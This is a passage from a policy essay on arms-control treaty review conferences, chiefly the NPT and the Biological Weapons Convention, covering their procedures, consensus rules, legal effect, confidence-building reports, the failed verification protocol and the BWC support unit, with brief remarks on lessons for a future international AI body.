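# Treaty review conferences: what they have added to arms control and safety treaties, and what they could add to an international AI body

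## What a treaty review conference is and what it can change

A treaty review conference is a meeting where a treaty's members assess how it is working and agree on further steps. Review conferences are a standard feature of arms control and are held at set intervals, usually every five years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which recognises only five states as nuclear powers, has had eleven, the latest in New York in April and May 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC), which each ban a whole class of weapon, also have review conferences. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, has them too. Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994, which covers civil nuclear power plants, hold similar review meetings every three years.

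A review conference is a scheduled opportunity to give a regime (the treaty together with the bodies and habits around it) duties, information, staff or powers that it lacks. Some of these treaties began with very few of these. The BWC entered into force in 1975 without inspectors, staff or routine reports from its members. Nicholas Sims, a historian of that treaty, described its review conferences as "putting flesh on the bare bones" of the text, as quoted in *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute. Review conferences matter for artificial intelligence because governments may find it easier to agree on a modest international body than on a strong one, and would then need some way to strengthen it later.

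### Three review clauses

A treaty's review clause is the article that sets when a review conference is held and what its task is. Three of these clauses are much alike but differ in what happens after the first review.

| | NPT, Article VIII.3 | BWC, Article XII | CWC, Article VIII.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Five years after entry into force | Five years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority of parties ask | Within a year of the end of the fifth year after entry into force |
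| Later reviews | At five-year intervals, if a majority of parties ask | No provision | Within a year of the end of the tenth year, then every five years unless members decide otherwise |
| Task | Check that the treaty's purposes and provisions are being realised | The same, taking account of new science and technology | Review how the convention operates, taking account of science and technology |

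Under the NPT's wording, another review conference takes place only if a majority of the states parties (the states that have legally bound themselves to the treaty) asks for one. The parties settled the matter in 1995 with a decision on strengthening the review process. VCDNP (2023), a Vienna research centre, traces today's five-yearly conferences to that decision and the treaty's wording. The BWC's drafters foresaw a single conference. The conferences since 1980 rest on practice and on their own decisions, such as one in 2011 to meet at least every five years. By contrast, Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for reviews without members having to request them.

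A treaty clause can also specify what a review must cover, though this has less effect than one might hope. Article XII requires BWC members to take account of scientific developments at each review, but according to Revill and colleagues, members have never done so systematically.

### From preparation to final document

Preparation starts well before the conference opens. For the NPT, a preparatory committee open to all parties meets in each of the three preceding years. The sessions before the 2031 conference will be in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*. The committee drafts the agenda and rules and may also make recommendations on substance, which is harder. At its last session before the 2026 conference, it set the dates and elected Viet Nam to the presidency but agreed on no recommendations, according to Reaching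 Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026). Preparation for BWC conferences used to take only a few days and deal with procedure. In 2016 members added a five-day session on substance, and by then, three months before the conference, they had submitted 39 working papers.

The conference lasts about three or four weeks. Ministers and ambassadors open with a general debate, and delegates then split into committees. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the division of work among the 2026 NPT conference's three main committees. Main Committee I covered disarmament and security assurances, Main Committee II covered safeguards (the inspections and accounting that check for diversion of nuclear material) and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and Main Committee III covered peaceful uses of nuclear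 energy. Each could set up smaller subsidiary bodies. A separate drafting committee edits texts without changing their substance. BWC conferences do most of this work in one Committee of the Whole, which can only recommend texts to the full conference.

The president then combines these strands into a draft final document, revises it as objections arrive, talks privately with the states most concerned about particular phrases, and submits the result to the full conference on the last day. In 2026 the president, Do Hung Viet, went through four versions without getting agreement. "My goal was to make everyone equally unhappy," he told the closing meeting, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*.

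A successful final document covers both the past and the years ahead. In the BWC's case, the backward-looking part goes through the treaty article by article and records what members take each one to mean. Delegates added a second part in 2002 because they could not agree on the article-by-article review. This part contains decisions and recommendations for the future, and it has since become one of the main things people judge a conference by. Failed conferences can also have a document titled "Final Document". The one the United Nations lists for the failed 2026 NPT conference consists of an account of how the meeting was organised, a list of papers, and the summary records.

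### Amendment conferences, annual meetings and boards

A review conference does not normally change the treaty's text. Amendments go through a separate procedure, sometimes with its own conference, and usually bind only the states that ratify them. According to NTI, an American security non-profit, an amendment under Article XI of the BWC takes effect once a majority of parties have accepted it, and only for the states that have accepted it.

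Annual meetings and governing boards are standing bodies, permanent organs that work between reviews. The CWC has both. Its Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, meets each year to pass the budget, elect officers and oversee compliance, and it can create subsidiary organs. Its Executive Council has 41 members, elected for two years, who supervise the secretariat and can ask a state to put right a breach within a set time. A CWC review conference is the same Conference of the States Parties sitting in special session, with the same powers. In April 2013, for instance, the third one amended the Conference's general procedures, as OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* records. (The OPCW is the organisation that carries out the convention.)

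The BWC has no comparable organ. Its members must take some decisions at a review conference just to keep existing arrangements in place. For example, the small support unit that serves the treaty would close if they failed to renew its mandate. The NPT is an intermediate case. It has no executive of its own, but its Article III, published in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, relies on agreements between states and the International Atomic Energy Agency, an older body with its own board and inspectors. How much credit a review conference deserves depends heavily on these differences.

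### The legal weight of a final document

States do not ratify a review conference's final document, so it does not bind them as a treaty does. It can still have legal effect, mainly by settling what the treaty means. Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" on its interpretation or application. This rule is also customary law, so it applies to states that never joined the Vienna Convention.

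In 2018 the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that the United Nations uses to codify law, set out how this applies to meetings of treaty members. Its conclusions are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). Under conclusion 11, the legal effect of a conference's decision depends first on the treaty and any rules of procedure. A decision may amount to a subsequent agreement if it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" on what the treaty means, whatever the procedure for adopting it. Conclusion 11 covers NPT and BWC review conferences. It does not cover meetings where states act as members of an organ of an international organisation, as they do under the CWC, but under conclusion 12 subsequent agreements can arise there too.

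The commentary in the International Law Commission's yearbook (2022) gives examples of parties agreeing on what a treaty means. The BWC bans biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification, without specifying whom or what they must harm. In 1991 the third review conference recorded that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste disagreed over whether an amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties at the time of its adoption or three-quarters of the growing number since. They chose the first reading by consensus, after arguing about whether they needed a formal amendment to do so. Japan agreed "only in this particular instance".

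An agreement at a conference on how to read a treaty has limited legal effect. The law presumes that the parties intend to interpret the treaty, not to amend it. The agreement need not be binding, and a court must give it appropriate weight but need not treat it as decisive. That weight depends partly on how clear and specific the wording is, and much conference text is neither clear nor specific. Many decisions only offer options, such as the list of taxes and fees that parties to the tobacco control convention could consider using to pay for regulation. The International Law Commission also observes that parties often do not intend their agreement to have any particular legal significance.

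Disagreement among the parties is the other limit, and the leading case is *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia argued before the International Court of Justice that Japan's whaling programme fell outside the exception for scientific research in the 1946 whaling convention. It relied partly on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, the body in which the convention's members meet. The Court held that such resolutions are not binding but may be relevant to interpretation when members adopt them by consensus or unanimous vote. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so the Court declined to treat them as a subsequent agreement on how to interpret the convention. It still found that Japan owed the Commission's recommendations due regard, because Japan had a duty to cooperate with the Commission.

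So outvoting a state does not produce an interpretation with the force of Article 31(3)(a). A majority text could still count as a supplementary aid to interpretation, which carries less weight. This reasoning concerns only the meaning of the treaty, so it gives no legal ground for requiring everyone's consent to a new working group or an extra member of staff. The treaty and the rules of procedure determine whether those decisions need everyone's consent.

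### Consensus in rule and in custom

Consensus means that a text is adopted without a vote because no state formally objects. It is weaker than unanimity, since a state may let a text through while disliking parts of it. In July 2025, for example, the United States allowed a UN working group on information security to adopt its final report, then dissociated itself from four passages. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper from the UN disarmament office, Ebo and Prizeman (2026) see a risk that states will pick and choose among their commitments in this way. The International Law Commission also considers that, legally, adoption by consensus is not enough to prove agreement in substance. *The False Binary* (2026), a paper on the NPT by the London think tank BASIC, likewise distinguishes a consensus document from genuine consensus.

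Many people assume that the rules of the NPT and BWC conferences require consensus. They do not. Rule 28 of the NPT conference, from which the BWC borrowed its own, tells delegates to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance and then sets out what to do if they fail:

1. The president defers the vote for 48 hours and keeps trying for general agreement.
2. If that does not work, the conference votes.
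3. The text passes with two-thirds of those present and voting, provided that the votes in favour also amount to a majority of all the states taking part.

The second condition matters because abstentions are not counted when calculating the two-thirds. Suppose 150 states take part, and 60 vote for a text, 20 vote against, and 70 abstain. The text has three-quarters of the votes cast but fails because it needs 76 votes for a majority of the 150 states.

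No NPT review conference has used this procedure to adopt a decision. Revill and colleagues, who surveyed BWC practice in 2021, found that BWC members had also avoided it up to then. One reason they give is that a president can hardly claim to have exhausted all efforts before the final day, when fewer than 48 hours remain. I think this is a real obstacle, but a conference could overcome it by setting an earlier deadline for its draft.

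The political reason is harder to overcome. Most governments think an NPT outcome adopted over objections would be weak, and Ebo and Prizeman suggest it might be impossible to carry out if the objectors were nuclear-armed states. The custom of consensus also extends beyond disarmament. When the Netherlands and others proposed in 2026 to hold the next conference a year earlier, Elbahtimy assumed they needed consensus, which they did not have.

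Critics say the consensus rule in effect gives every state a veto, and Mexico has made this argument in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The rule also lets states with similar doubts stay silent while one delegation objects. Conference presidents have found ways to soften it. At the 1985 NPT conference, President Mohammed Shaker used "agreeing to disagree". *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, credits this approach with helping to get the final declaration adopted.

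States can also break the custom of consensus without destroying the forum. Those reviewing the UN programme on illicit small arms could vote, but for many years they did not. In 2018 they voted on disputed paragraphs about ammunition, then adopted the whole document by 98 votes to none, and afterwards returned to consensus. The CWC's voting rule is in the treaty itself, and requires a 24-hour delay and then a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Its members have used votes to win new powers, though outside the review conference.

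### Five kinds of result and four questions

What a conference adds can take five forms, which differ in how much they ask of states afterwards.

- An interpretation is an agreed statement of what the treaty already means or covers. BWC members have used one to read a ban on the use of biological weapons into a treaty that does not spell it out.
- A reporting duty is a commitment to supply information regularly, such as the annual exchanges that BWC members agreed in 1986.
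- A new body is an office or committee that did not exist before. The BWC's support unit, created in 2006, had three staff in 2021.
- A mandate for further talks gives a group a task and usually a deadline. The 2022 BWC conference set up a working group that must adopt its report by consensus and send it to the next review conference, or to an earlier special one, as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recalls.
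- A new legal text is an amendment or a protocol, meaning a separate instrument attached to the treaty. It creates the firmest obligations, but only for states that accept it.

A resolution can lead to an amendment. In 1990 the parties to the London convention on dumping at sea resolved that the convention was the right forum to deal with radioactive waste placed under the seabed from ships. In 1993 they adopted an amendment that built on that resolution.

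Four questions help in judging a review conference. The first is what the conference added, rather than what it repeated or praised. Final documents reuse a lot of old language, so a long text may contain little that is new.

The second question is whether the addition was binding. Often it is only partly binding, as when states agree on an interpretation that a court must weigh but need not follow. A promise without legal force can still change what governments do, so the third question is whether anyone carried it out. The BWC is a cautionary example. Its support unit compiled a paper for the 2016 conference on how members were complying with the treaty, and only 29 of the 177 states parties contributed. Five years earlier, when the treaty had fewer members, 36 contributed.

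The last question, whether it could have happened without the review, is the hardest to answer because it requires guessing about events that did not take place. The answer depends partly on which other bodies could have done the same thing. A CWC review conference can do little that the annual session could not do by the same majority, so it deserves credit mostly for timing and attention. Far fewer bodies could do what a BWC review conference does, but governments blocked in one forum sometimes find another. In 1996, when the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva could not reach consensus on the treaty banning nuclear tests, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote.

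## Biological Weapons Convention: annual reports and agreed interpretations

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and has only fifteen articles. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, to destroy any they hold, and not to help anyone else obtain them. It had 189 states parties in September 2025, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper by the treaty's small staff, the BWC Implementation Support Unit. It still has no inspectors and no organisation to carry it out. A state that suspects a violation can consult other members under Article V, or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto.

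Review conferences have filled part of this gap without asking states to ratify anything. They created a yearly exchange of information, agreed on what the treaty covers, and set up a procedure for hearing complaints.

### The annual reports

In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, while the US government suspected an accident at a military plant. The treaty gave them no routine way to exchange facts. In September 1986 the second review conference agreed that members "are to implement" four exchanges of information, which became known as confidence-building measures (CBMs). Their stated aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology.

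The conference left the forms to experts from 39 states, who met in the spring of 1987 and set a deadline of 15 April each year for information on the previous calendar year. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) recounts that the UN Secretariat ruled out using its regular budget, and that the members did not expressly agree to cover the costs. For almost twenty years, the UN disarmament office compiled the reports as they arrived, untranslated, in a printed document that typically ran to over 1,000 pages. The office had no explicit authority to send reminders.

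In 1991 the third review conference widened the exchange to cover biological defence programmes, past weapons programmes, legislation and vaccine plants. It also added a cover sheet for states with nothing to report. In 2006 members kept the forms unchanged but modernised how they submit them. They agreed to name national contact points and gave a new support unit the job of collecting reports and sending reminders. The 2011 conference revised the forms and dropped one, and members have not changed them since.

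| Form | Information a state supplies | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cover sheet, with the options "nothing to declare" and "nothing new to declare" | 1991 |
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with very high safety standards, or that specialise in work directly related to the convention | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National biological defence programmes | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks of disease, and similar events caused by toxins, that depart from the normal pattern | 1986 |
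| C | Steps to encourage publication of research and peaceful use of the results | 1986 |
| D | Contacts between scientists, including joint research | 1986, dropped in 2011 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other national measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive research programmes | 1991 |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | 1991 |

The 1986 conference added a reporting duty that was not in the treaty and described it as politically binding. Later conferences "urged" or "called upon" states to report, which is weaker than the 1986 wording, "are to implement". Shearer, Potter and colleagues write in *BWC confidence-building measures* (2024) that members still disagree over whether they must report or are only encouraged to. States face no penalty for sending nothing.

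### Who reports, and who can read the reports

Seventeen states reported in the first year. It took until 2021 for half the members to do so.

| Year | Reports | Share of states parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | about 16% |
| 1991 | 43 | about 36% |
| 1996 | 52 | about 38% |
| 2003 | 35 | about 23% |
| 2006 | 58 | about 37% |
| 2011 | 69 | about 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | 47% |
| 2021 | 92 | 50% |
| 2023 | 104 | 56% |
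| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | 57% |

CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a briefing by an independent observer of the treaty's meetings, gives 106 reports for 2023, while Shearer and colleagues counted 104. The difference does not affect the trend.

Neither revision of the forms had an obvious effect on these numbers. After the 1991 conference asked for much more information, the count stayed close to 40 for three years and then rose to 51. After the 2011 conference tried to make the forms easier to use, the count fell from 69 to 65 in two years. Holding a conference may raise the count a little. It jumped from 29 to 43 in 1991, and there was a small peak in 2016, which CBW Events links to the attention the review conference brought to the subject.

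Practical help better explains the recent growth. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told members in an August 2025 briefing that his staff had run 55 training events on the reports since 2022, with participants from 145 states parties (United Nations, 2025). The number of members that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. He credited outreach, funded mostly by voluntary donations, and greater interest among governments, and warned that the gains could reverse if the donations stopped. The support unit's work does not explain the whole increase, since reports rose from 35 in 2003 to 58 in 2006, before the unit had started work.

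Only a third of member states, 63 in all, reported in each of the six years to 2025. Only nine reported every year from 1987 to 2021, including the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and Germany.

Most of the reports are also closed to the public. Every member can read all of them, but each state decides whether to publish its own. From 2017 to 2021, between 35 and 40 per cent were public. In 2023, 31 out of 104 were. In August 2025, 35 per cent of the 102 received by then were public. That is about 36 reports from 189 members, so independent researchers have current official information on fewer than one member in five.

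### Why the reports have had limited value

Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how members could get more from the exchange. They invited more than 160 individuals and offices in 87 countries to take part. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, including 38 who worked on national delegations and 15 independent experts. They sorted the answers under 73 codes and focused on themes that came up in at least ten interviews, or that delegates and independent experts raised at clearly different rates.

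They conclude that the reports "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence that members are complying. They give four reasons: too few states report, readers doubt that the reports are complete and accurate, hardly anyone analyses them, and most are closed to the public. These problems make one another worse. The support unit has no mandate to analyse the reports, so any analysis falls to governments with other priorities. A government has little reason to spend weeks collecting information that has no clear use.

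An interview study can identify what practitioners see as the obstacles, but it cannot measure how much confidence the reports have created. The team chose people for their expertise, and those who accepted probably care more about the subject than those who did not. Still, the sample extended beyond enthusiasts to include people from Malawi, Togo and Uganda, each of which had sent only one report between 1987 and 2021.

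The support unit found a similar pattern when it polled about 60 national contact points, the officials who handle their countries' reports, at a workshop in late 2024. Only 7 per cent regularly read other countries' reports, 34 per cent sometimes did, and 59 per cent hardly ever or never did. A third spent more than two weeks preparing their own. Some had no legal power to make other ministries provide the information. Yet 77 per cent saw value in members discussing the reports, which suggests that many think the reports could be useful but are poorly used at present. Feakes cautioned that the group was not necessarily representative.

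Inaccuracy is the hardest weakness to fix because nobody checks the contents of the reports. A state can easily submit them while violating the treaty. The Soviet Union reported every year from 1987 while it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

Feakes defended the reports by reminding members that they were not designed to test compliance. CBW Events notes that compiling a report makes ministries talk to each other, shows a government whether it knows about all the relevant work on its territory, and can reveal where it needs outside help. A state gets these benefits even if no other state reads its report.

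Members have disagreed for years about what to change. Simpler forms might lead more states to report but would give readers less information, while fuller forms could have the opposite effect. Between 2018 and 2020 states submitted ten working papers on the subject but reached no consensus. Russia wants states to declare military biomedical work they carry out in other countries, a proposal that reflects its complaints about American activity abroad. Switzerland wants the support unit to compile factual information from the reports. Iran has asked where that information would come from and opposes the use of open sources.

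In February 2026 delegates still disagreed about whether even to list past proposals (CBW Events, 2026). In August the current working group provisionally agreed on the passages of its own report that cover the annual reports (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). That agreement lapses if members cannot agree on the whole report. The group's last scheduled session is on 7–11 December 2026.

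The exchange might have come about without a review conference. The UN General Assembly set up a voluntary register of conventional arms transfers by resolution in December 1991, and it could have invited reports on biology in the same way. But such a scheme would have rested on a resolution addressed to all UN members, not on an agreement among the states bound by the ban. The treaty had no annual meeting or governing body in 1986 that could have started the exchange. The review conference therefore deserves most of the credit for starting it, though later conferences share the blame for leaving the forms unchanged since 2011.

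### Extending the ban to new science

Genetic engineering was at an early stage when negotiators wrote the convention. They avoided a list of banned organisms, which would have dated quickly. Article I instead covers biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if their types and quantities have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether an agent is lawful therefore depends on why someone holds it, so a vaccine laboratory can lawfully keep a bacterium that would be banned in a bomb.

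Successive conferences have applied this wording to the science of their day. The first, in 1980, found that Article I was broad enough to cover recent developments. In 1986 members expressly included artificially created agents and synthetic versions of toxins. In 1996 they mentioned molecular biology and the results of genome studies. The 2006 declaration, reprinted in the Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011), went further. It places agents "naturally or artificially created or altered", and their components, within the ban, and extends Article I to advances in any science that bears on the treaty, not only biology.

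That wider reach has become more useful over time. When the working group met in August 2026, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, pointed to recent reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Under the 2006 reading, the ban already covers a virus made that way for a hostile purpose, so members need no new text.

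The conferences added less here than the length of their declarations suggests, because the convention's original wording already covered any method of production. A lawyer could have argued in 1975 that an engineered toxin was illegal. The conferences' statements made it harder for a government to argue the opposite, since its own delegation had joined the consensus. The statements have the same weight in interpreting the convention as any clear agreement among its members, and they took effect without needing approval from national parliaments.

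It is difficult to establish without inspections whether states have followed this interpretation. The interpretation also does not settle the usual dispute, which is about purpose. A state accused over a new agent is more likely to say that it needed the agent for vaccines or defence than to claim that Article I does not apply to modern biology. A broad statement about science, such as this interpretation, cannot show whether the state's explanation is true.

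### Reading a ban on use into the treaty

Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons, but it does not mention using them. The negotiators left that to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits chemical and biological warfare. Many states had joined the protocol with reservations, which are formal statements that limit what a state accepts. Some kept the right to retaliate in kind if an enemy used such weapons first.

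In 1996 the fourth review conference closed the gap by agreement, declaring that any use of biological agents or toxins that is not consistent with peaceful purposes "is effectively a violation of Article I". The 2006 declaration repeats the point under two articles.

Members used the word "effectively" because the treaty does not list use among the banned acts. They reasoned that a state cannot use a biological weapon without first having one, so any user must already have broken the ban on acquiring or retaining it. This holds even if the agent started out as a legitimate research sample, because a government that keeps it for an attack no longer has a peaceful justification for it.

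In 1996 Iran, which had suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, proposed a formal amendment to add "use" to the treaty's title and to Article I. It argued that if members agree that the treaty bans use, they should write the ban into the text. Iran raised the idea again at later conferences.

An amendment would have given the ban on use the firmest basis, but amending the treaty is slow and could have weakened it for a time. Today 95 of the 189 parties would have to accept an amendment before it took effect, and it would then bind only those that had accepted it. A state that had not accepted it could have cited it as evidence that the original text allowed use. Opening Article I to one change would also have invited proposals for others.

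The agreed understanding avoided these problems because it applied to the existing treaty and did not divide members into groups with different obligations. But members had to accept softer wording and a statement that a court would have to weigh alongside the treaty text. They have never adopted Iran's amendment.

The understanding has changed how officials describe the treaty. UNODA now says that the convention "effectively prohibits" use as well as development and production. The 2006 conference also called reservations that allow retaliation "totally incompatible" with the complete prohibition of these weapons, and it welcomed steps by some states to withdraw theirs. Nobody can show that the 1996 declaration prevented an attack, and its more likely effect is to deny governments a legal excuse for one.

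The review conference was probably necessary for this result, at least in 1996. The General Assembly could have condemned the use of biological weapons, as the Geneva Protocol already did, but only the convention's members could agree on how to interpret it, and they had no regular annual meetings at the time. They could have called a special conference, as they had in 1994 to consider verification, but with a review already scheduled they did not need to.

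### The consultation procedure and its two uses

Article V requires members to consult one another about problems, but it sets no timetable or procedure for calling a meeting. In 1986 the second review conference agreed that any member could request a consultative meeting open to all members, which had to convene promptly. The 1991 conference added deadlines. A request goes to the depositaries, the three governments that keep the treaty's records (the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia). They hold an informal meeting within 30 days to make arrangements, and the formal meeting must open within 60 days of the request.

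Cuba was the first to use the procedure. In October 1996 an American crop-spraying aircraft flew south over the island, and Cuban pilots reported seeing it release a mist. Some weeks later Cuban authorities found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, in the province of Matanzas. Cuba accused the United States of spreading it. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft visible to another plane. The accusation concerned damage to crops, and the 1991 conference had expressly placed agents harmful to plants within Article I.

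Members met in Geneva in August 1997, heard both governments and invited written comments. Most of the states that sent comments saw no causal link between the flight and the insects. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that members could not reach a definitive conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. Members generally agreed, however, that the process had met the requirements of Article V and of the 1991 rules.

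The second case was more hostile. In June 2022, four months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia asked for a meeting about Ukrainian laboratories that had received American support, alleging that Ukraine and the United States were breaking Articles I and IV. They answered that the laboratories did public health work and that the American programme helped to keep dangerous pathogens secure. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, but most of its work took place in early September. Its final report recorded no consensus among members on Russia's questions.

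Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed that a commission of the Council's members investigate. On 2 November 2022 only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed, and the Council made no finding on the laboratories. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists the Russian charges among the events that led members back to discussing verification.

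In both cases the procedure gave the accuser a hearing within about two months and pressed the accused government to answer in front of the other members. States have followed this addition to Article V, although it has no more legal force than other conference decisions. Without it, Cuba would have had little choice but to take its complaint to the Security Council, where the state it accused had a veto.

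The consultative meetings worked by consensus, so the accused state could similarly block any finding against itself. The meetings also had no inspectors to gather evidence. Members discussed the Cuban case ten months after the flight and had to judge it largely from what the two governments told them.

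## Biological Weapons Convention: the failed verification protocol, the support unit and the present working group

In the early 1990s many governments wanted the convention to have inspectors and its own organisation, like those that negotiators were designing for chemical weapons. They worked on it for ten years and failed. Since then, review conferences have added yearly meetings, an office that now has four staff, and a working group that has spent four years deciding what to add next.

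### From a study group to a draft protocol

At the third review conference, in September 1991, members could not agree to negotiate on verification, meaning checks on whether members comply. The United States doubted that such checks could work for biology. Members instead set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint", so governments could take part without committing themselves to a new treaty.

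VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993, chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth. The experts listed 21 possible verification measures. Some, such as government declarations, satellite images and searches of scientific journals, work from a distance. Others require people on site to interview staff, look at equipment or take samples. For each measure, the experts considered what it could reveal, whether it could tell banned work from permitted work, what it would cost and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They reported in September 1993 that no single measure was enough, but that some, particularly in combination, could increase confidence that members were complying.

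The 1991 conference had also agreed that the depositaries would call a special conference to consider the experts' report if a majority of members asked for one. A majority did, and the special conference met in September 1994, two years before the next scheduled review. It created the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all members, to draft measures for a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate included verification only as a possibility. It also covered peaceful cooperation in biology under Article X, which many developing countries wanted in return for accepting inspections.

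The Ad Hoc Group held 24 sessions between January 1995 and August 2001, also under Tóth. In 1997 it began working from a "rolling text", a single draft in which square brackets marked the disputed words. The 1996 review conference had urged it to finish before the next one, due in 2001. Many brackets still remained in March 2001, so Tóth issued a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have worked roughly as follows:

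1. Each member declares its biological defence programmes, its laboratories with the highest safety standards and certain other facilities every year.
2. Inspectors from a new organisation visit a random selection of the declared facilities.
3. If a declaration looks wrong or incomplete, other members can ask for an explanation, which may lead to a further visit.
4. A member that suspects a violation can request an investigation, and an executive council of member states votes on whether it goes ahead.

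### Why the United States rejected it

After George W. Bush became president in January 2001, his administration reviewed the draft. On 25 July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the United States could not support the text and that redrafting would not fix it.

He argued mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats. A biological weapons programme needs little space and uses much of the same equipment as a vaccine plant. A government could keep the work away from declared sites, or clean up before inspectors arrived. Supporters replied that nobody had expected the protocol to catch every violation. Declarations would give governments something to compare with their own intelligence, and a state with a secret programme would have to keep its false declarations consistent for years while risking an investigation.

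Mahley also argued that visits would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The United States had the largest biotechnology industry and a large biological defence programme, so inspectors would have had many sites to visit there. Supporters answered that hosts could restrict what inspectors saw, and that American chemical companies already received inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty. Some critics suspected that the United States government had more to hide than trade secrets. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American defence projects that the government had not declared in its annual reports, including a test model of a Soviet germ bomb.

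The third American objection was that the protocol could weaken the export controls the United States coordinated with its allies, because some developing countries wanted it to limit richer countries' freedom to refuse sales of biological equipment. Supporters replied that Tóth's text left each decision to the exporting government. They also complained that American negotiators had pressed for fewer and less intrusive visits, and that the United States then criticised the result as too weak.

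The American doubts about routine visits had some basis. The Soviet Union had hidden much of its weapons programme inside a civilian organisation, and random visits to declared sites might well have missed it. The doubts apply less to investigations of suspicious outbreaks. After the 1979 deaths in Sverdlovsk, for instance, outside doctors with early access to patients and hospital records could have tested the Soviet claim that tainted meat was the cause. The United States rejected the whole approach, including these investigations, which were more promising than routine visits.

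The protocol might have failed even without the American announcement. China, Iran and Pakistan were among the members that had their own objections to Tóth's text, and the announcement meant they never had to decide whether to block it.

The fifth review conference opened in November 2001, weeks after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. On the last day the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Other members would not accept this, and delegates suspended the conference for a year rather than let it end in failure.

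The Ad Hoc Group has not met since August 2001, but members have never ended its mandate. The *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) states that the present working group does not "supersede, supplant or change" that mandate. In theory, members could reconvene the Ad Hoc Group.

### Yearly meetings in place of negotiations

When the conference resumed in November 2002, the states parties could agree only on a programme of meetings for the next three years. Each year experts would meet for two weeks, and the states parties for one week a few months later. The meetings covered national laws and the security of dangerous pathogens in 2003, disease surveillance and the response to suspected attacks in 2004, and codes of conduct for scientists in 2005.

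The meetings had a mandate to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on these subjects. Decisions on substance had to wait for the next review conference. Governments compared laws and laboratory rules, and some found ideas to copy, but none were required to act on the discussions.

The new programme was a poor substitute for a protocol, but it kept officials in touch while they had nothing to negotiate. Later conferences renewed it in different forms. In practice, members now meet every year, but each series of meetings expires unless a review conference agrees on another.

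### A support unit with three staff, then four

The sixth review conference created the Implementation Support Unit in December 2006, and it began work in August 2007 as part of the UN disarmament office in Geneva. Until then, the UN had provided staff mainly for meetings. The new unit's job was to organise meetings, collect the annual reports, keep members in touch with one another and encourage other states to join. The 2011 conference added a database of offers of and requests for help, and a programme that pays for delegates from developing countries to attend meetings.

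These extra tasks brought no extra staff for over a decade.

| Decision | Full-time posts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 review conference | 3 | 2007–2011 |
| 2011 review conference | 3 | 2012–2016 |
| 2016 review conference | 3 | 2017–2021 |
| 2022 review conference | 4 | 2023–2027 |
| Draft recommendations, October 2025 | 7 | No fixed end |

Over the same years, the convention's membership grew from about 155 states to 189. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the model many governments had in mind, employs around 500 people.

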